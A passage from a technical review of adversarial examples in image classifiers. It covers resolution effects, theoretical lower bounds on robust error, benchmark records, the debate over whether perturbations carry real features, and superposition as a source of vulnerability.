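- There were about ten images per dimension at 32 by 32 pixels but barely more than one at 96 by 96. With so few images, the narrow sides of a box tend to look narrower than they are, which may explain part of the rise in the rate.

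The exact rates and how fast they rise are therefore uncertain. The conclusion about the bound is much more certain, because for the average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels, the rate would have to be overestimated by a factor of more than a thousand for the bound to be informative at γ = 10⁻⁴.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

If the bound is vacuous, the theorem gives no reason to expect larger images to be more vulnerable, but they were in experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The researchers shrank each picture to four sizes and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. They used four network designs, each either without a defence or with adversarial training, JPEG compression of the inputs, or software that removes noise from the inputs. For each network, they found the value of γ at which their attack fooled it on 90 per cent of the images it had originally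 classified correctly.

The table converts γ for the most robust network at each size into brightness steps per pixel value, out of 255.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These are upper limits, since a better attack might need smaller changes. The trend also appears when the share of images the attack has to fool is set above or below 90 per cent.

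The results look different when the change is measured by its total ℓ2 length. A 400-by-400 image has about 6.25 times the ℓ2 length of the same image at 64 by 64. The budget needed to fool every classifier grows by the same factor in the enlarged-digit theorem, but stays constant in the cube theorem if U is fixed. In these experiments, the length needed grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, depending on the collection. This is closer to the cube theorem's prediction, although the images clearly do not meet its conditions.

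Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. If each label covers at least a share V of the cube, the attacker needs an extra ℓ2 length of no more than about

√( ln(1/V) / π )

For a label that covers a thousandth of the cube, this is 1.5 for any image size, so it matters less as images grow. In their experiments, a targeted attack on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the γ of an untargeted one at 64 by 64 pixels and 2.2 times at 400 by 400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was higher at the largest size than at the smallest. The extended theorem contains the same U as the original, so it is vacuous for these images too, and its correct prediction of the trend on two collections is not evidence that geometry is the cause.

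They leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, from the images or from the networks. The averaging step in the proof by Shafahi and colleagues helps narrow this down. A robust classifier for 64-by-64 images can also classify 256-by-256 images if each block of 16 pixels is first averaged into one. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier is at least as robust at a given γ as the small one. The best possible robust accuracy at a given γ therefore cannot fall as the resolution rises, provided the small images are block averages of the large ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank their images by a slightly different method, but that probably doesn't explain a drop this large. The extra vulnerability of the larger images is more likely to come from how the networks were designed and trained than from a limit on all classifiers.

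Their adversarial training may have contributed. It attacked each image with at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual in such attacks, no training image moved by more than 2 at any resolution. Spread evenly, that is 4.6 brightness levels per value at 64 by 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400 by 400, so the networks for larger images trained against weaker attacks per pixel. This cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the networks without adversarial training also became easier to fool as the images grew.

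Networks for smaller images were typically less accurate on unattacked images. Shrinking the images could reduce accuracy most on tasks such as ResynthDB, where the clues to which generator made an image may be in its finest details.

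## Whether the accuracy cost lies in the task or the training

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary images than other networks, and even less accurate under attack. If an attacker can make images of different classes identical, the classes overlap and no classifier can avoid the drop in accuracy. If the cause is too few training images, or the limits of current designs and training methods, the drop could shrink. To tell these causes apart, researchers have calculated the best result any classifier could achieve on a set of images, and have tested whether networks improve with more images and more parameters.

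### Pairs of images that an attacker can make identical

An attacker can make two images identical if they are no more than 2ε apart, which is why Pal and colleagues required that distance between classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the same fact to find the lowest possible robust error for any task with two equally common classes.

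Four points on a line show how the calculation works, with cats at 0 and 5 and dogs at 2 and 11.

- With a budget of 1, the attacker can move the cat at 0 and the dog at 2 to the same place. No other cat and dog are close enough, so the best classifier loses one point in four, and the lowest robust error is 25 per cent.
- With a budget of 1.5, the dog at 2 also collides with the cat at 5. The classifier can give up that one dog and get the other three points right, so the lowest error is still 25 per cent.
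- With a budget of 3, the cat at 5 also collides with the dog at 11. The points now form two separate colliding pairs, and the classifier loses one point from each. The lowest error is 50 per cent, which a classifier can reach by always answering "cat".

The lowest robust error is therefore m/(2k), where k is the number of images in each class and m is the largest number of colliding pairs that have no image in common. The König–Egerváry theorem, a classic result about matchings, guarantees that some classifier achieves this error.

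For classes with infinitely many possible images, the pairing becomes a problem in optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Moving a cat onto a dog costs 0 if the attacker can make the two identical and 1 if not. Then

lowest robust error = ½ · (1 − cheapest average cost)

In the example with a budget of 1, one of the two cats can be moved at zero cost, so the transport cost is ½ and the error is ¼. This result doesn't depend on concentration of measure or on the classifier already making mistakes, and it applies at every budget. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to find the lowest error under attack.

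On some tasks, no training method can achieve the best possible robustness without losing some standard accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes exactly. Suppose one coordinate has mean 2 or −2 depending on the class, 100 others have mean 0.3 or −0.3, and every coordinate has standard deviation 1. The most accurate classifier uses them all and is right 99.98 per cent of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can remove the difference between the class means in the 100 weak coordinates, so the most robust classifier ignores them. It is right 95.5 per cent of the time under attack, but only 97.7 per cent of the time without one. This resembles the trade-off Tsipras and colleagues proved. The trade-off disappears if the attacker's perturbation set has the same shape as the noise in the data, because one classifier is then best at every budget.

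With more than two classes, the attacker may be able to make three or more images identical. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) assign each image the probability that the classifier gets it right under attack. For any group of images from different classes that the attacker can make identical, these probabilities add up to at most 1. The researchers then search by computer for the probabilities with the highest average within this limit.

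Choosing answers at random can make a classifier more accurate under attack. Suppose an attacker can alter images of a cat, a dog and a frog so that any two become identical, but not all three. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image can get only one of the three right under attack, while one that picks at random between the two possible animals gets each right half the time.

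### The budgets at which errors become unavoidable

On standard image sets, errors become unavoidable only at perturbation budgets larger than those commonly used. For ℓ∞ changes, this follows from the gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. For ℓ2 changes, the figures in this table come from Dai and colleagues, who used the full training sets.

| Images and distance | Common budget | Larger budget at which the lowest possible error is still zero |
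|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

For CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes, the lowest possible error rises above zero at a budget between 2 and 3. At a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three images from different classes that an attacker could make identical. Bhagoji and colleagues compared only one pair of classes from each image set, with 2,000 images per class. For ℓ∞ changes, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same grey.

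Trained networks make far more errors than these limits require. Dai and colleagues trained a network with TRADES on 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, birds and ships. At an ℓ2 budget where the best possible classifier makes almost no errors, the network's error was about 60 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for guessing. Larger networks helped only a little at small budgets and not at all at large ones. Networks with a mathematical guarantee of robustness had a guaranteed error of 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1 and 80 per cent at 2, where the lowest possible error is zero.

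Like those gaps, a lowest possible error of zero on collected images doesn't show that the classes are separate. On average, the lowest possible error on collected images is less than the unavoidable error on new ones. The calculation does show that collisions between collected images cannot explain the errors today's networks make on those images.

### How correct examples can lower accuracy

Adversarial training can reduce standard accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and every altered image has the correct label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues made this argument for linear regression in 2020.

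A case with two features shows the mechanism. A learner predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features, whose true weights are 1 and 0. Across ordinary inputs, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10. The few training examples so far don't involve either feature. The learner is biased toward small weights, as many training methods are, and sets both to 0. Its mean squared error is 1.

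Now add one altered example in which both features equal 1, with the correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The first weight has improved, but the second was right before and is now wrong. Ordinary inputs vary more in the second feature, so the mean squared error rises to

¼ · 1 + ¼ · 10 = 2.75

The example contained no mistake. The learner had too little data to know which feature deserved the credit.

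Unlabelled inputs can solve this problem because they show how much each feature normally varies. The learner can then fit the new example while changing its predictions on ordinary inputs as little as possible. This gives weights of 10/11 and 1/11 and an error of 0.09, much lower than before the altered example was added. The accuracy cost in this case came from a shortage of data.

### More images raise both accuracies

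Image classifiers have also improved with more data, as the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues on sample sizes would suggest. Designers can have an ordinary classifier guess labels for unlabelled photographs, then use those photographs for adversarial training. Since 2021, leading networks have also trained on generated images.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of robust networks. They test each network with AutoAttack and replace the result if another attack finds a lower accuracy. They exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimization for each input, because these often only make attacks harder to run. The table uses figures from their paper and from an earlier version of the RobustBench site, all for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The second column gives the depth and then the width of each WideResNet, a common image network.

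| Year | Network | Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34-10 | CIFAR-10 only | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 28-10 | Unlabelled images added | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | CIFAR-10 only | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Extra images added | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | Generated images added | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | Better generated images added | 93.3% | 70.7% |

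The 2017 network is from Mądry and colleagues, and the 2019 network is from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The two 2020 networks give the cleanest comparison because both come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* and have the same design. Training on extra images raised standard accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. If the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had been as good as the task allows, one accuracy could not have risen without the other falling. So at least 5.8 points of its loss in standard accuracy were not inherent to robustness.

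The later networks also used better training methods, so the gains in the table are not all due to data. Network size has mattered less. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a 28-10 network had 92.4 per cent standard accuracy and 67.3 per cent robust accuracy. The much larger 70-16 network raised standard accuracy by less than a point and robust accuracy by 3.4 points.

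### A predicted ceiling near 90 per cent

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, which differed in how closely their output resembled real photographs. To the results they fitted a formula of the kind that predicts how language models improve with size:

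loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data set grow. E is the loss that remains, and both B and E fall as the generated images become more realistic.

According to the formula, the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training budget, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.6 per cent robust accuracy, against 70.7 per cent for the earlier network of 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a 94-16 network on 500 million examples, mostly generated, and reached 93.7 per cent standard accuracy and 73.7 per cent robust accuracy.

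The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent with perfectly realistic images and unlimited computing. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The paper's best network needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

This ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data, for one family of networks and one training method. Another method could have a different E. Bartoldson and colleagues still suspected that the limit was real, because some attacked images might no longer match their labels.

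To check, three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made the team's best network misclassify. The three people then labelled the original images, and their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than on the attacked versions. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5 per cent, very close to the predicted ceiling.

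Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had apparently turned the image into one of a different animal or vehicle. The rest were unclear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.5 per cent.

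The agreement between the two estimates of 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human estimate comes from three researchers on one team, who saw only changes designed to fool a network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack aimed at people could lower human accuracy further.

The invalid images are also consistent with the finding that collected CIFAR-10 images cannot collide at this budget, because an altered deer that looks like a horse may be unlike any horse in the collection. A classifier could still label it "deer" and score perfectly on the benchmark, but most people would label it differently.

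### Where the records stand in 2026

When *VanillaBench* compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones in July 2026, the newest robust network there dated from 2024. These are the most robust ones it lists for each task, under AutoAttack:

| Images and budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
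| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 is uncertain. All four networks use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training. Croce and colleagues list the first of them at 73.1 per cent, just behind Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.7 per cent. The 73.1 per cent figure probably comes from an attack stronger than AutoAttack, since Croce's list gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

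The best ordinary networks often have more advanced designs than the robust ones, so the last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness itself. When *VanillaBench* compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of standard accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 3.5 at the ℓ2 budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older networks. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.6 per cent in 2019 to 77.4 per cent in 2024.

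Designers can still favour one accuracy over the other. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.2 per cent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.7 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255. It is more accurate than the record network on ordinary images but less accurate under attack.

### How much each cause explains

Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network gets 632 of the 10,000 test images wrong without any attack and another 1,997 wrong under attack.

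Overlapping classes explain none of these errors if overlap means that two collected images can become identical. If it means that people no longer see the original class, overlap explains the 727 invalid images, or about 28 per cent of the errors. People could still label the other 1,902 images, or 19 per cent of the test set, but the network misclassified them. The true share due to overlap could be higher or lower, because this estimate relies on a few people's judgement and on attacks designed for one network.

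Limited data probably explains more of the remaining errors than limited network size. Extra images added 8.7 points of robust accuracy to one design, whereas a much larger network added 3.4 points. But the two are hard to separate at today's scale. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good generated images, the most compute-efficient way to improve was to increase the numbers of parameters and images at about the same rate. Their formula suggests that doing both could add about 16 points, but would take an impractical amount of compute.

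The training method may be a larger obstacle at higher perturbation budgets. In Yang and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, adversarial training succeeded on most training images but failed on new ones, which is what a shortage of data would produce. At the larger ℓ2 budgets that Dai and colleagues tested, networks failed even on images for which a nearly perfect classifier exists, and using larger networks did not help.

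It is harder to tell how much of the loss in standard accuracy comes from the task and how much from the training. The record network is 5.8 points below the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but only about 1.6 points below a smaller ordinary WideResNet. Extra images recovered 5.8 points for the 2020 design, so much of the earlier loss came from limited data. Nobody has shown whether a robust classifier could reach 99.5 per cent standard accuracy on new images.

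The division between task and training for CIFAR-10 may not hold for other datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and usual perturbation budget, but ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. Its larger accuracy loss could come from classes that are closer together, from too little data, or from both. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how many attacked ImageNet images become invalid at the benchmark's budget, so it is unknown how much of ImageNet's 12-point gap lies in the task.

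## Whether adversarial perturbations carry real features

Extra images and better training methods have raised robust accuracy, but how much further they can raise it depends partly on what adversarial perturbations contain. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many contain patterns that really predict the label. If so, better training could not remove those patterns without changing what the network relies on. Perturbations may instead exploit accidents of one trained network, such as a kink in its decision boundary left by overfitting or by its random starting weights. Better training could remove such accidents without losing anything useful.

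In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Goh and Nakkiran, had doubted the relabelling experiment but got the same effect when they rebuilt it independently. The dispute is therefore over what the experiment means.

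### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, suspected that the usual attack mixes useful patterns with accidental ones. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog to make a classifier label it "plane". Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack probably makes the picture slightly bluer, and blueness is real evidence of a plane. The rest of the change may fool only the attacked network.

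To isolate that remainder, he trained ten more networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. His attack looks for the allowed change that minimizes

L(f, x + δ, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true label)

where f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the ten others. The change has to fool f while the others still give the right answer. He then tried the altered images on a new network that had played no part in the attack. He also repeated the deterministic relabelling experiment, in which every image gets the label of the next class on the list. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget was 2.5.

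| | Usual attack, ℓ∞ | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | Usual attack, ℓ2 | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| New network gives the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the altered images: real photographs put in the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Same network: real photographs put in the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

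His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but almost never fooled another one. A network trained on the perturbed images learned to match their visible content to the wrong label, as if the perturbations weren't there. So perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network are common at these perturbation sizes, even though the usual attack mostly finds a different kind.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear rule can tell black from white under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.9. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through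 the data, the network was robust. Memorising the wrong labels had made the network's output change steeply with its input, as one would expect from Bubeck and Sellke's law.

He also objected that every data set has non-robust features under the definition. For example, one can take a robust feature, such as overall brightness, and change its value only on altered images that never occur naturally. The new feature agrees with brightness on every real image, but an attacker can reverse it. If he is right, we learn nothing particular about photographs from the definition, and the argument depends on the experiments.

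Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are accidents, but replied that removing these will not end the vulnerability as long as others come from useful features. They also added Nakkiran's images to their earlier comparison, in which the network designs that learned most from altered images were also the easiest to fool with transferred attacks. His images fell on the same trend line, as they hardly transferred and networks learned nothing from them. This is fair evidence that transfer and learning are linked, because his attack prevented transfer but did not force the images to be useless for training.

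### Copying the first network

Every image in the relabelling experiment has the label that the first network predicts for it. A new network trained on those images might therefore be copying the first network (distillation), and the perturbations might not matter.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that one network can copy what another has learned without perturbed images. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1 per cent test accuracy. He then had it label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on those images and labels reached 49.7 per cent test accuracy.

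The copying even works with images from another task. Wallace used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91 per cent of real digits correctly. In a smaller example, he gave random labels to 32 points in a square, trained a network to fit them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples of the first. The second network was right on 23 of the 32 points. Since the labels were random, it could only have learned about the first network.

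Engstrom and colleagues answered that this restates their own hypothesis. The copy can learn only what the first network learned, and if that were useless quirks, the copy would fail on real photographs. Nakkiran's images are also evidence against simple copying. The first network gave almost all of them their assigned labels, yet a network trained on them classified 2.5 per cent of photographs correctly.

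The reply is convincing, but Wallace's experiments limit what the relabelling result can prove. A half-trained network may classify a horse on grass as a frog because of the green background, which anyone can see. So learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that the useful patterns are invisible or fragile.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much visible patterns contribute. He trained a classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten linear features that he could prove were robust. With random target labels, it classified 23.5 per cent of real photographs correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing, and more complex robust features might have explained more. With deterministic targets, it scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Robust features therefore account for part of the random version's result, so the deterministic version is better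 evidence that perturbations carry real features.

### Patterns that help only one way of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed that a real feature should help networks that learn without labels, as well as classifiers trained with them. They wanted this harder test because a feature can predict labels without being real. If someone stamps the same meaningless mark on every training picture of a cat, a classifier can learn to predict "cat" from the mark, even though the mark isn't a real feature of cats.

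They used versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet that they rebuilt with a robust network or an ordinary one, following the method of Ilyas and colleagues. On each version, they trained networks in four ways:

- Supervised learning predicts the labels.
- Contrastive learning gives similar outputs to two altered copies of one image and different outputs to different images.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden parts of an image.
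- Diffusion removes random noise from an image.

They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's outputs and tested it on ordinary photographs. Their measure, relative usefulness, divides this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on the original images. A value of 1 means the rebuilt images were as good as the originals.

| Images and learning method | Rebuilt with a robust network | Rebuilt with an ordinary network |
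|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny ImageNet, contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Robust features helped every method, while non-robust features helped supervised learning but did little for the others. Non-robust features taken from the other methods also helped mainly the method they came from. Images carrying the non-robust features of a contrastive network gave 60 per cent accuracy with contrastive learning, 19 per cent with supervised learning and 10 per cent, no better than guessing, with masked image modelling.

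Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, and they suggest combining several methods in adversarial training.

Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between methods is not absolute. One classifier was right on 78.5 per cent of unaltered images and 70.3 per cent after an attack aimed at the contrastive objective. When they reduced that attack to its simplest form, the classifier was right on only 33.2 per cent.

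It is also debatable whether a real feature has to pass this test. In images rebuilt with an ordinary network, only a faint pattern predicts the label. Methods that fill in missing parts or remove noise are trained mainly to reproduce the visible picture, so their outputs may not preserve that pattern. The linear classifier then has to predict the label from those outputs. The results show that these patterns matter little to a model trained without labels, but they don't refute Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that the patterns predict the labels.

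### Sorting adversarial examples

If some adversarial perturbations carry real features and others do not, it should be possible to count each kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* defines an "adversarial bug" as an adversarial example that works without adding or removing a predictive pattern, and offers a way to recognise one.

1. Train four more networks exactly like the attacked one, except for their random starting weights, and average their outputs.
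2. Measure how much this average changes between the original image and the altered one.
3. Divide by the typical difference between two real images from the two classes concerned.

A score near 1 means the other networks classify the altered image as something different from the original. A score near 0 means the change hardly affects them, so the attack exploited something specific to one network. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, counting only attacks that succeeded.

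| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Attacks scoring below 0.01 | Attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary, 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary, 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary, 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained, 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
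| Adversarially trained, 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

With a very small perturbation budget, up to about two-thirds of the successful attacks on an ordinary network look like bugs, depending on the cutoff used. At the usual budget of 8/255, almost none do. Adversarial training shifts this pattern to larger budgets.

These shares measure what one attack finds, so they are weak evidence about which perturbations exist. Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at 8/255, the same budget at which the usual attack found almost none. With a large enough budget, an attack that follows the gradient tends to find predictive patterns, presumably because training has made them the strongest signal in the network.

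The score also counts anything that fools the four other networks as a property of the data. Those networks share a design, a training method and a set of images, so they could also share flaws that are not properties of the data, such as those that Schmidt and colleagues attribute to too little training data.

A second check did support the method. After flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95 per cent of the usual adversarial examples kept the attacker's label, while 86 per cent of Nakkiran-style examples returned to their correct label.

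### Fragile parts of visible patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggested that many non-robust features are small pieces of patterns that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can alter such a piece with a small perturbation, which looks like noise on its own.

To test this, they trained a network on relabelled adversarial examples, in which only non-robust features should predict the label. They then tested it on images they had rebuilt with a robust network, in which only robust features should predict it. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the trained network would do no better than guessing.

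With random target labels, it classified 21 to 23 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing. On ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, it got 24 to 31 per cent, against 11 per cent for guessing. With deterministic targets, which make robust features point to the wrong class, accuracy was 11 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 per cent on ImageNet-9. The effect on CIFAR-10 is very small in this stricter test.

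Li and colleagues found that networks trained on images rebuilt with a robust network are not very robust. Under AutoAttack, one kept 19 per cent accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about 12 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which is larger because it allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.87. For the least robust of their four learning methods, the figure was 0.2 per cent. They took this as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Another explanation is that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features.

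*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives a different reading. At 8/255, a network trained on images rebuilt to exclude non-robust features had 2.0 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. Only 9.6 per cent of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so bugs can't account for the gap. Most of the attacks used predictive patterns, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features from the rebuilt images anyway. This would be expected if robust patterns are made of fragile parts, because ordinary training can pick out those parts.

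### More features than dimensions

Some researchers now look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. Here a feature is anything a network represents, a broader meaning than Ilyas and colleagues use. A layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and a feature is often a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 perpendicular directions, but networks seem to store many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

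Suppose a layer has two dimensions and five features, which point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the layer's activity extends in that feature's direction. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the network reads feature 1 as 0.31 although it is absent. If only feature 3 is present, the network reads feature 1 as −0.81. This interference does little harm when few features are present at once, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses small false readings.

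An attacker can make the interference add up by raising features 1, 2 and 5 slightly and lowering 3 and 4. A total change of ℓ2 length 0.1 then moves the reading of feature 1 by 0.16, whereas it could move it by only 0.10 if every feature had its own dimension. When the directions are evenly spread, this multiplier is

√(number of features / number of dimensions)

so 100 features in 20 dimensions give about 2.2. The small contributions accumulate much as the weak features do in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Here the overlap comes from the network's way of storing things, though, and most of the altered features may have nothing to do with the answer.

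Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature is rarer, because rare features are seldom active at the same time. They trained 30 of these networks, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each with changes of 10 per cent of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a more than threefold increase for toy networks of this kind.

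Adversarial training also reduced superposition. The toy networks stored fewer features per dimension after it, and the average overlap in ordinary networks was about twice that in robust ones. But vulnerability dipped where features were stored in opposite pairs, and robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

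Nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis studied it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features at a time, on ResNet-18 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. Robust networks may also ignore fine detail, which could make their activity easier to reconstruct regardless of how much superposition they have, but Gorton and Lewis could think of no alternative explanation.

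Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, an average of 351 features were active under a many-step attack, compared with 126 without an attack. This fits the theory, but a one-step attack raised the average only to 128. A plotting error exaggerated the difference in an earlier version.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the attacks that superposition should produce. In their task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence in total. They could therefore recompute the true label after an attack, and they counted only changes that left it the same. Their network is linear and has fewer hidden dimensions than classes. The best change of a given ℓ2 length for turning class j into class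 k is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that maps the input into the hidden layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Every input number moves in proportion to how well its own class lines up with the step from j to k. Evidence for unrelated classes moves too, if their directions overlap with that step.

Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match and a random change would score about 0. The match alone is weak evidence for superposition, because the steepest direction in a linear network has this form whether or not the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cautions that an attack formula does not establish the cause.

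Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks that also fooled a second network rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Correlations in the data shape those arrangements, so networks trained on similar data should have similar weak points. They also report the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers whose last layer they had deliberately narrowed. They regard superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

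If this is right, an adversarial perturbation may activate useful features, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain why a network can learn from relabelled adversarial images. But the attack would succeed only because the network happens to store those features in overlapping directions.

### What better training can remove

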